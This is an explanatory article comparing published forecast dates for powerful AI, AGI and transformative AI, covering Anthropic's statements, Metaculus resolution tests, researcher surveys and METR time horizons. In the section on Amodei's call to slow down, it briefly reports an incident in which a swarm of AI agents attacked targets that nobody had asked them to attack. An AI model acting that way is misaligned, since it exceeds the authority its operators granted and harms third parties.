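# How forecast dates for powerful AI, AGI and transformative AI compare

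## The forecasts and the terms needed to compare them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that could do most or all of the intellectual work people do. The term has no agreed definition, so many forecasters write their own, and some prefer another term, such as transformative AI. That means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, whatever abilities produce the change. Companies, academics, forecasting sites and research groups all publish dates for such milestones, ranging from late 2026 to the next century. Two people who give different dates may disagree about how fast AI is improving, or they may be forecasting different kinds of AI.

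The earliest dates are for what Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls powerful AI. This means AI that is more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, can do any remote work for days or weeks, and can run as millions of fast copies. Anthropic gave the White House its expected date in March 2025. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been less precise about the date in his essays. The Decoder reported on an October 2024 essay in *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible*, Fortune (2026) reported on another from January 2026, and Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

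Anyone can forecast on the public site Metaculus when weakly general AI and general AI will arrive. Each milestone has a fixed list of tests that one system must pass. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports a survey of 2,778 published AI researchers. Some questions were about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others were about full automation of labor (FAOL), which is reached when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) covers the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record). The panel's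 milestone, called LEAP AGI here, is commercially available AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all non-physical work, within a cost limit.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that models the automation of AI research, uses three milestones:

- Automated Coder (AC): an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR): the company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers without AI.
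- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The group's dates come from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) and, most recently, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* also includes a 2021 forecast of transformative AI by the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky.

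| Source | Milestone | Date or range | Made | Kind of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Decoder, on Amodei | Powerful AI | 2026 | October 2024 | "As early as" |
| Anthropic | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 | March 2025 | Expected date, no probability |
| Fortune, on Amodei | Powerful AI | Early 2027 to early 2028 | January 2026 | "As soon as" |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | AGI (meaning TED-AI) | 2027 | April 2025 | Most likely year |
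| Lifland and colleagues | SAR | 2027 | November 2026 | "Likely", without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | Before 2028 | November 2026 | 35–65% chance |
| Amodei | Powerful AI | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | June 2026 | "Likely", if scaling laws hold |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | September 2027 (September 2026 – November 2029) | Mid-2026 | Median and quartiles |
| AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo | AC | Mid-2028 | April 2026 | Median |
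| Metaculus | General AI | November 2030 (March 2028 – October 2036) | Mid-2026 | Median and quartiles |
| Grace and colleagues | HLMI | 2047 | October 2023 | Median |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | LEAP AGI | 2050 (2039–2065) | April–May 2026 | Median and quartiles, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Futures Project, quoting Karnofsky | Transformative AI | 2060 | 2021 | Median, approximate |
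| Grace and colleagues | FAOL | 2116 | October 2023 | Median |

### What kind of date it is

Someone who says "2030" rarely means that 2030 is certain. Behind the single year there is usually a probability distribution, which is 100 percentage points spread over the possible dates. Suppose a forecaster called Ana spreads hers like this for AI that can do all of a programmer's work:

| Period | Chance it arrives then | Chance it has arrived by the end |
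|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 30% |
| 2029 | 15% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 75% |
| 2036–2050 | 15% | 90% |
| Later or never | 10% | |

Ana's mode, or single most likely year, is 2028. Her median, the date by which she gives a 50% chance that the milestone has arrived, is in the middle of 2030. Her quartiles, the dates by which she gives 25% and 75% chances, are late 2028 and the end of 2035, so half of her probability lies between those dates and a quarter lies after 2035. If a journalist asked for the earliest date she takes seriously, she could fairly answer "as early as 2027", a year to which she gives a 10% chance. The same forecast can therefore be reported as 2027, 2028 or 2030.

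The mode comes before the median here because Ana's distribution has a long tail of late dates, and this is common in AI forecasts. It has caused real confusion. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* in November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Soon afterwards the AI Futures Project complained that *The Guardian* and other papers had set the old most likely year beside the output of a newer model, as if the two were the same kind of number. Kokotajlo's median really had moved, from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, but anyone who measures from 2027 adds a year to the move. (The newer model's output was a different quantity again: the date it produces when every input sits at its median value, which can differ from the median of its simulations.)

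Ana's distribution includes the possibility that the milestone never arrives. Other forecasts are conditional on its arrival. Say a second forecaster gives a 60% chance that it ever arrives and, if it does, even odds that it arrives by 2040. The chance of arrival by 2040 is then 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%, so 2040 is not a median in Ana's sense. The AGI date in LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute survey, is also conditional. The median expert gave an 80% chance of arrival before 2100 and, if that happens, a median of 2050 and an upper quartile of 2065. Multiplying these gives about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the unconditional median somewhere in the late 2050s. This conversion is rough because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.

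Forecasters also need resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether and when a forecast question counts as answered. "AI will do lawyers' work by 2030" has none, so two honest people could disagree in 2030 about whether it came true. "By the end of 2030 a company will sell a system whose contracts five named lawyers accept 95 times out of 100" can be checked, though a system might pass and still be unable to replace a lawyer. The Metaculus criteria for general AI include a two-hour conversation in which judges try to tell the machine from a person. The prediction market Manifold copied these criteria for its own version of *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The LEAP question resolves when more than half the panelists agree that AGI exists. Anthropic lists properties of powerful AI but doesn't name a test or a judge, so people may well argue in 2027 about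 whether the forecast came true.

### Time horizon

Several forecasts build on a measurement called the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, developed the measurement and explains it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts; for others, METR relies on experts' estimates. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

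In symbols, if t is the length of a task and h is the 50% horizon, the fitted chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Take an invented agent with h = 4 hours and b = 1. It has even odds on a four-hour task, and on a one-hour task its chance is 1 / (1 + 1/4), or 80%, so its 80% time horizon is one hour. Both horizons come off the same curve, which is why METR (2026) warns against treating them as independent measurements.

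A four-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the agent works unattended. The agent usually finishes much faster. An employer could not necessarily hand over every job of under four hours, because some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, and most jobs are messier than METR's tasks and depend on context that a newcomer lacks. Horizons also vary by domain, and METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks.

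The error bars are also wide. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In May 2026 it added a warning that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The trend is more certain than any single estimate. Horizons have doubled every six to seven months over the long run, and extending the trend in METR's original 2025 paper gives a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in 2030. But in the nine months after that paper, horizons grew about sixfold, compared with two- to threefold at the long-run rate. Forecasters have to judge which of the two rates to extrapolate, because the data do not settle it.

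### What can separate two dates

A gap between two published dates can have any of these causes, usually several at once:

- How high the bar is. LEAP AGI has to beat a professional at the 90th percentile, TED-AI the top experts, and powerful AI the winners of Nobel Prizes.
- How many kinds of work the milestone covers. AC concerns coding alone, while HLMI takes in every task.
- Whether physical work, cost or deployment counts. LEAP AGI leaves out physical work, must be on sale, and may cost at most five times as much as the human labor it replaces. HLMI includes physical work and has to be cheaper than people, but nobody needs to have adopted it.
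- How the forecaster states the probability. Besides the difference between a median, a mode and an "as early as", the form of the question matters. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers to name the year by which HLMI would be 50% likely, and the answers came out at 17 years away. They asked others how likely it was by certain fixed years, and the same 50% point came out at 34.
- When the forecaster made it. In late October 2025 the median on the general AI question at Metaculus was June 2033. By mid-2026 it was November 2030, on the same question.
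- What the forecaster assumes. Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Its members admit that they had not been clear about this before, and that some of them had been assuming one thing while their documents implied another.
- What the forecaster believes about AI progress. One open question is how much easier each successive doubling of the time horizon will be than the one before. In the AI Futures Project's model, METR notes, that single parameter can move the arrival of AC anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

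Real disagreement is the part of a gap between two forecasts that remains when the milestone, the wording and the date of asking are the same. Only differing beliefs about AI progress produce it. Definitional difference is the part that would vanish if both forecasters answered about the same milestone in the same words. It comes from differences in the bar, the range of work, the conditions about cost and deployment, the form of the probability, and any assumption written into the question. The date of asking is a separate source of difference, because a researcher who answered in 2023 might agree completely today with one who answered last month.

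Using the same definition does not make forecasts fully comparable, because two people can read it and picture different machines. Some apparent disagreement may come from this difference in interpretation.

### Two ways to compare

There are two ways to pull the causes apart. One is to keep the forecaster and change the milestone, which isolates the effect of the definition. The other is to keep the milestone and change the forecaster, which isolates the disagreement. Suppose Ana and a colleague, Ben, answer the same two questions on the same day and give these medians:

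| | All of a programmer's work | All paid work, physical work included |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2030 | 2038 |
| Ben | 2034 | 2052 |

Each row shows one forecaster's dates for both milestones. Ana's date for all paid work, the harder milestone, is eight years later than Ana's date for programming, while Ben's is 18 years later. Each column shows both forecasters' dates for one milestone. Ana and Ben are four years apart on programming and 14 years apart on all paid work.

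If a newspaper printed only Ana's 2030 and Ben's 2052, both under the label "AGI", the forecasts would appear to be 22 years apart. If we use Ana's other answer to split that gap, eight years come from the difference in definitions and 14 from disagreement. If we use Ben's, 18 come from definitions and only four from disagreement. The definitional share is therefore either 36% or 82%, and both calculations are correct. They differ because Ana and Ben also disagree about how long it takes to get from programming to everything else. Any single percentage for the definitional share depends on whose other answer is used, so it is more honest to give a range.

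Published forecasts rarely fill all four cells. Grace and colleagues fill a row, because they asked one population of researchers about both HLMI and FAOL. The AI Futures Project fills a column, with two people's forecasts for TED-AI. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median was December 2030 and his colleague Eli Lifland's was January 2035. Anthropic's 2025 statement fills only one cell, powerful AI, so comparing it with the researchers' 2047 or 2116 first requires estimating how one side would have answered the other's question.

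## Company statements: Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI

Amodei defined powerful AI in October 2024 in *Machines of Loving Grace*, which describes what very capable AI could do for medicine, poverty and government in the five to ten years after it arrives. He needed a definition to mark the start of that period, and he avoided the term AGI because he finds it imprecise and full of science-fiction baggage. Five months later, Anthropic (2025) included a shorter definition, with a forecast date, in a submission to the White House on AI policy. The shorter definition is noticeably easier to satisfy, so it matters which definition the date applies to.

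### The definition, property by property

Amodei defines powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. His examples of what it could do are proving unsolved theorems, writing extremely good novels and building difficult software from scratch. By intelligence he means general problem-solving ability, including reasoning, planning and creativity. Three of his five fields have no Nobel Prize, so the comparison is loose, and he presumably means the few best people in each field. The White House version of the definition requires the AI only to match Nobel Prize winners and omits writing from the example fields.

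The AI also has all the interfaces of a person working from home: text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet. It can use them to order materials, direct experiments, instruct people or make videos. Amodei's hardest requirement is that it do all of these things more skillfully than the most capable people in the world. Anthropic left that out of the White House version, which only requires that the AI be able to use the interfaces. A system that was excellent at mathematics but mediocre at editing video would fail the 2024 definition and might pass the 2025 one.

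Powerful AI is also autonomous. It takes on tasks of hours, days or weeks and completes them as a smart employee would, asking for clarification when necessary. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at an AI safety nonprofit, pointed out in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* that it is unclear whether these are the times a person or the AI would need. If an AI works ten times as fast as a person and doesn't stop for nights or weekends, it does 1,680 hours of human work in one week, or 42 working weeks. A task of "weeks" could therefore take an employee a few weeks or a couple of years.

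Powerful AI has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. In theory, it could also design new ones for itself. Both versions include this requirement.

In the last part of the 2024 definition, the developer can use the training hardware to run millions of copies of the finished model, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies can work on separate tasks or together, as people do, perhaps with some specially trained for particular jobs. Amodei based the "millions" on the size he expected computing clusters to reach by about 2027. AI in 2024 already worked at roughly the speed he described, reading a page in a couple of seconds and writing one in about 20. The White House version leaves out copies and speed, except to the extent that the slogan both documents share, "a country of geniuses in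 a datacenter", implies them.

Amodei does not expect this "country of geniuses in a datacenter" to transform the world overnight. Cells and animals develop at their own speed, so a cancer cure may take some minimum time that no amount of intelligence can shorten. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but lack the data to choose between them. Intelligence also can't make chaotic systems predictable or break the laws of physics, and clinical trials and people's habits change slowly. He thinks AI will find ways around some of these obstacles, for instance by inventing laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals, but that doing so will take time.

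All of these limits slow the effects of powerful AI after it arrives. They are not part of the threshold, so powerful AI could exist for a while before the world looked much different. In January 2026 Amodei said that AI more capable than everyone might be only one to two years away, while the disruption of half of entry-level white-collar jobs would take one to five years. Unemployment figures would therefore test his forecast about jobs rather than his forecast of when powerful AI arrives.

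### How firm the dates are

Three more documents with forecast dates followed in 2026. In January, Amodei turned from the benefits of powerful AI to its risks in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), which repeated the 2024 definition in full. In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) described two scenarios for competition between the United States and China. In June, Amodei argued that governments were moving too slowly. The statements give no percentages, so those in this table are interpretations of their wording.

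| Made | Wording | Arrival by | Probability that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, Amodei | "could come as early as 2026" | End of 2026 | 5–30% |
| March 2025, Anthropic, submission | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | End of 2027 | 15–60% |
| March 2025, Anthropic, submission | "will be built during this Administration" | January 2029 | 80% or more |
| March 2025, Anthropic, web post | "we expect", for late 2026 or early 2027 | Mid-2027 | Over 50% |
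| January 2026, Amodei | "a decent chance" in one to two years | January 2028 | 20–60% |
| January 2026, Amodei | "a very strong chance" in the next few years | About 2030 | 80–95% |
| May 2026, Anthropic | "we expect transformative AI systems to have arrived" | 2028 | Over 50% |
| June 2026, Amodei | "likely", if scaling laws hold for another year or two | Mid-2028 | 55–85%, if they hold |

Anthropic's web post announcing the White House submission is firmer than the submission itself and has a narrower window. In the post, Anthropic also credits the forecast to Amodei's 2024 essay, where he had written only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. Greenblatt noticed the mismatch. He reads "we expect" as a probability above 50% and "could" as perhaps 25%, and for his own analysis he settled on about 50% by early 2027. He had some reason to take the firmer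 version seriously, because Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held roughly this view.

A single unchanged forecast could account for every statement in the table from 2024 to 2026 except the web post. For example, someone could have made all the others while holding these invented odds of powerful AI arriving: 10% by the end of 2026, 30% by mid-2027, 50% by the start of 2028, 60% by mid-2028, 80% by January 2029 and 85% by 2030. The median would be the start of 2028, about a year later than the date usually attributed to Anthropic, which rests on the least representative statement. Amodei may well have been more confident than this example assumes.

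Press coverage has tended to overstate Amodei's forecast. In his January essay, he wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away but could also be considerably further out. Fortune took this to mean that AI as capable as all humans will arrive within two years, and called it possibly his most explicit prediction yet.

ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of a newsletter about AI in China, asks why Anthropic's forecast of 2026–2027 had become 2028 by May. The criticism is only partly fair, because expecting powerful AI by 2028 is compatible with expecting it in early 2027. The May paper also used the term "transformative AI", but Anthropic tied it to the level of intelligence in the "country of geniuses" and so meant much the same thing as before. Still, if Anthropic had really expected powerful AI within a year, it would probably have written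 something stronger than that it "may be close at hand".

The phrase "a year or two" has a similar problem. In January it meant by January 2028, and in June it meant by mid-2028, so the end date moved later by as much time as had passed. Amodei's confidence seems to have risen over the same period, from "a decent chance" to "likely", although "likely" was conditional on the scaling laws holding. For example, if he gave the scaling laws an 80% chance of holding, and powerful AI a 75% chance if they did, the probability of powerful AI by that route would be 60%.

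He bases his forecast mostly on trends. He and his co-founders were among the first to document scaling laws, the finding that AI gets predictably better at nearly every measurable mental skill as developers add computing power and training tasks. He argues that if this continues, AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years. He also says AI already speeds up Anthropic's work on its next models, and in January he thought AI might be only one or two years from building its successors by itself. It is hard to get a date from these trends because scaling laws describe how fast scores rise, and nobody knows which score corresponds to a Nobel Prize winner.

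METR's time horizons give a rough idea of how much Anthropic's forecast depends on the pace of progress. In January, Amodei cited a 50% horizon of about four hours for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, meaning that it succeeds half the time at tasks that take people about four hours. Reaching a 40-hour working week would take 3.3 doublings. That would happen in the second half of 2027 at METR's long-run rate, or in late 2026 at the faster recent rate. Anthropic's window therefore needed the faster rate to continue, and even then AI would fail at half of its week-long tasks.

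### Amodei's call to slow down

In January, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". On September 12 he published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) calls this a real reversal and attributes it to two developments. AI systems had begun to help build their successors across the industry, including at Anthropic, and a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) also asks whether Amodei is changing his doctrine.

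PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes Amodei's hope that slowing down would give "an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability". He repeated the message on television the next day, in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. On November 30 he published a second part, in which he revealed a training delay, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

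Amodei's appeal for more time suggests that he thinks the dangerous threshold, "critical levels of capability", is near, since an extra year or two would matter much less if it were twenty years off. The appeal isn't a forecast, though, and that threshold is a different milestone from powerful AI.

The appeal also makes the old forecast harder to judge. Anthropic's 2025 statements had no condition about a deliberate slowdown, whereas the AI Futures Project now includes one in its forecasts. Anthropic is also one of the few forecasters whose own actions can make its forecast fail. If powerful AI arrives in 2028 after companies have deliberately slowed down, Anthropic could argue that it was right about the technology and wrong only about policy. Outsiders would need to know how long the delays had lasted to judge that claim.

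### Greenblatt's test

Because Anthropic had named no test, Greenblatt wrote one in November 2025. He asked what a system would be able to do if it really fit Amodei's description, and arrived at three abilities:

- AI research. The AI advances the field of AI at least about as fast as human researchers would, and people step in only rarely, for instance to settle a trade-off between priorities.
- Remote scientific work. In most relevant fields the AI can take over nearly everything that a given company or laboratory does at a computer, once it has enough background.
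- Remote office work. The AI can do the vast majority of the white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

The AI doesn't have to do all this work everywhere at once, since there may not be enough chips to run enough copies. Greenblatt guesses there would be enough copies to do more than a quarter of America's remote white-collar work.

If AI obviously has none of these abilities at the start of July 2027, the forecast is false. Greenblatt takes "early 2027" to mean the first four months of the year and adds two more to be generous. He puts most weight on AI research, because companies will automate their own work as soon as they can and their employees will know whether it has happened. The other abilities may take longer to judge, because an AI needs time to learn the background of a job and a company might keep its best model to itself. Anthropic's forecast can come true even if powerful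 AI isn't for sale, and in April 2026 the company released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners.

Many outcomes would fall between these two standards. For example, if AI did all of Anthropic's research in July 2027 but still couldn't be trusted with most office jobs, the forecast would be neither clearly false by Greenblatt's test nor true by Amodei's definition. Greenblatt also considered a weaker reading of that definition, in which AI could fill any single job but could not run a whole research organization without people, because a million copies of one genius might lack the variety of minds found in a large company. He rejected this reading because Amodei describes a country of geniuses, which is hard to reconcile with an AI that can't replace a company. That seems right, though someone defending the forecast in 2027 might well use the weaker reading.

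Greenblatt gave the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true. He wanted earlier milestones to check it against, but Anthropic had offered only one. In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. Greenblatt says the 90% prediction did not come true on time. He also doesn't think the share of code written by AI is a good measure, because Anthropic's staff reported that Claude was making them only 20–40% faster when it was probably writing most of their code. In June 2026, Amodei put AI's share at "most of the code" at major AI companies, which is still less than essentially all of it.

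Greenblatt made his own milestones by working backward from powerful AI in March 2027 and shortening the schedule of *AI 2027* to about 60% of its length. They describe what he thought Anthropic should expect, not what he expected himself.

| By | What AI does inside an AI company | Research engineers work |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day | 1.8 times as fast |
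| June 2026 | Usually completes two-week tasks | Almost 3 times as fast |
| September 2026 | Usually completes tasks of many months | About 5 times as fast |
| December 2026 | Does virtually all research engineering | |
| February 2027 | Does virtually all AI research | |
| March 2027 | Meets the definition of powerful AI | |

### Where each property stands in December 2026

The most striking evidence is for intellect. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it with Claude, and the volunteers behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it the next day. Proving unsolved theorems was one of Amodei's examples, and this was the most famous of them. A person steered the early work, but Zvi Mowshowitz (2026),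 in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

But Amodei wrote "most relevant fields", and mathematics is only one of the five he listed. A computer can check answers in mathematics and in much of programming, which makes it easier to train an AI and to know when it has succeeded. Biology has to be tested by experiment, engineering designs have to be built, and novels have to be read, so a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is weak evidence about whether Claude can write an extremely good novel.

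The closest measurement of the ability to do any remote job is the *Remote Labor Index*. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

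The best agent in that comparison, at 41.3%, still falls short of a working freelancer on most projects, and Amodei's 2024 definition requires AI to beat the best people in the world. But the odds of success rose from about 1:39 to about 7:10 in a little over a year, a 27-fold increase. If the odds kept growing at that pace, the score would be about 85% on July 1, 2027. Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and the projects that agents still fail may be the hardest ones. Even so, a score of 41.3% is not good evidence that agents are far from completing the rest.

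Agents now work autonomously for days. In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher. Amodei's definition allows for several models working together, so a team counts. If "weeks" in that definition refers to how long the AI works, agents have come close on this kind of task, and if it refers to human working time, they have probably passed it. It is less clear whether they could do the same on other kinds of task. Everyone on the Fermat project knew exactly what a finished proof would look like, while a smart employee often has to find out what the boss wants. METR's tasks can't measure work of this length, so they don't settle the question.

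The speed requirement was already met in 2024, but the number of copies is harder to check. According to Live Science (2026) in *Why would you ruin your career?*, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents, 1% of a million, for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. But the definition concerns how many copies the training hardware could run, not how many anyone has used on one problem. In its 2025 submission, Anthropic projected that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts of power by 2027. Epoch AI (2026), in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, lists the largest data center operating in September at 0.946 gigawatts. A developer can link several data centers for one training run, so the comparison isn't exact, but the hardware looks more likely to be late than early.

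As Amodei worded it, control of physical equipment is the easiest property to satisfy. Software has run laboratory robots for decades, and an AI that can write software can send them instructions. An AI that can identify which experiments are worth running would be new, but that ability depends on intellect rather than control of equipment.

The evidence on Greenblatt's milestones is mixed. His milestone for October or November 2026 was AI that could usually complete huge software projects from scratch, provided the results were easy to check, and this autumn's giant computer-checked proofs closely resemble that. His December milestone was AI doing virtually all research engineering. Google DeepMind has not reached it. Decrypt (2026), in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, reported in October that about 88% of the company's code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.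 Anthropic may be further along. Anthropic's forecast period has only just begun, and Greenblatt's deadline is almost seven months away.

### Dates from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

When Greenblatt wrote, he knew of no other AI company with an official date for AGI. OpenAI had come closest, with the aim of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Redwood Research, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described this as an internal goal that the company plans around and warned that the dates might be quite wrong. A company can sensibly aim for a date that it thinks it will probably miss, so the goal is not a forecast. It also covers only AI research, one of Greenblatt's three abilities, and falls eight months after his deadline for Anthropic. Safety researchers at Google DeepMind were vaguer. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), they found it plausible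 that developers would build powerful AI systems by 2030, which could mean a 10% chance or a 60% one. They defined such systems as AI that at least matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, which is a higher bar than LEAP AGI's 90th percentile but lower than Amodei's standard of the best people in the world.

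## Crowd forecasts: the Metaculus questions on general AI

Anthropic gave a date for powerful AI but no test for it. On Metaculus, whoever writes a question sets the tests, and anyone can forecast a date. About 1,800 people have forecast when AI will be weakly general, and their latest median is September 3, 2027. About 1,900 have forecast when it will be general, and their latest median is November 8, 2030. The tests are specific but some are odd, and both dates may depend on the ones that involve an old video game and a model Ferrari.

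### How Metaculus combines and scores forecasts

Metaculus averages everyone's latest probability distributions, giving recent ones more weight, and takes the median and quartiles from the result. Wide quartiles can therefore come from forecasters who are unsure or from confident forecasters who disagree. Suppose one person is certain that general AI will arrive in 2027–2029, another is certain it will arrive in 2035–2045, and they have equal weight. The quartiles of the average are about 2028 and 2040, a wider spread than either person's forecast. The median falls somewhere between 2029 and 2035, a period in which both are sure general AI will not arrive.

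Metaculus ranks the forecasts from oldest to newest and gives the nth one a weight proportional to e^√n. With 1,900 forecasts, the newest 60 or so carry half the weight. This keeps the result current, since a forecast made in 2020 and never updated shouldn't count for much, but it also makes the result depend heavily on a few dozen recent forecasters.

When a question resolves, Metaculus scores people by how much probability they had put on the true date. For a date question, the score that compares a forecaster with the others is

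score = 50 × (ln p − average of ln q)

where p is the probability density the forecaster gave to the true date and q is the density each other forecaster gave it. Someone who gave it twice the others' typical density gets about 35 points, and someone who gave it half as much loses 35. Metaculus averages this over the time the question was open, so being right early pays better than being right at the end. With a logarithmic score, people do best on average by reporting what they really believe. They get nothing, however, until the question resolves, and both of these questions opened in 2020.

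### The tests for weakly general AI

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) began as an attempt to narrow the range of expert opinion. Its background text, reproduced by Our World in Data (2023), cites a survey whose middle half of probability ran from 2040 to well past 2100. The question requires one unified system to pass four tests that a typical college graduate could pass easily. "Unified" means that the system can, for example, explain its answer to a mathematics problem or describe what it sees in a game, so a developer can't simply combine four specialist programs.

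| Requirement | Closest public result | Met by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | In 2025, people took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute chats | Probably |
| Score 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | 96% in 2022, by a Google model fine-tuned for the test | Almost certainly |
| Reach the 75th percentile on a full SAT mathematics section, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | 89th percentile in 2023, by GPT-4 | Score yes, training data probably not |
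| Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | A specialist program, Go-Explore, cleared the level with far more play | Unclear |

The Loebner Prize was an annual contest for chatbots, and nobody ever won the silver medal, which was for fooling judges in a text conversation. The contest last ran in 2019, so a system can now only pass a test of the same type. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen's 2025 experiment, shown in the table, came close to such a test. Each participant chatted with a person and a machine at the same time, but the conversations were short, and GPT-4.5 did well only when told to play a particular character.

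A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that takes some common sense to resolve. In "Maria couldn't lift her daughter because she was too heavy", "she" is the daughter, but changing "heavy" to "weak" makes "she" refer to Maria. Resolving these pronouns was hard for computers when the question opened but has been easy for years.

The SAT requirement excludes models trained on ten or more SAT exams. Current models can do mathematics far beyond the SAT, but developers train them on much of the internet, which surely contains more exams than that. Read strictly, the requirement disqualifies every leading model. A developer could train a new model without the exams, but doing so would be very expensive and serve no other purpose.

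The remaining test is *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a player must collect keys and avoid traps for a long time before earning many points. Go-Explore solved it by saving promising positions and returning to them, but it was a program for exploring games and could not have discussed its progress. There is no well-known attempt to meet the 100-hour limit with a leading general-purpose model, and a company has little to gain from trying. The date will probably depend on this test and on whether anyone runs it.

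A confident and credible statement that a system could pass the tests is enough, so a developer doesn't have to run them. In a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts can decide by majority vote. The question could therefore resolve because of a press release or a vote to overlook the rule about SAT exams.

### The tests for general AI

The general AI question also requires a single unified system, but the tasks only have to be ones that at least some people can do. It has four requirements:

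- Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which participants can exchange text, images and audio files. The judges have to ask difficult questions that favor the human participants and try to expose the machine. One well-designed demonstration is enough.
- Given suitable robotic hardware and instructions written for people, assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, a 1979 racing car, or something equivalent. One demonstration is enough here too.
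- Score at least 75% in every subject of the MMLU benchmark, a collection of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, and at least 90% on average.
- Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, with its first answer to each.

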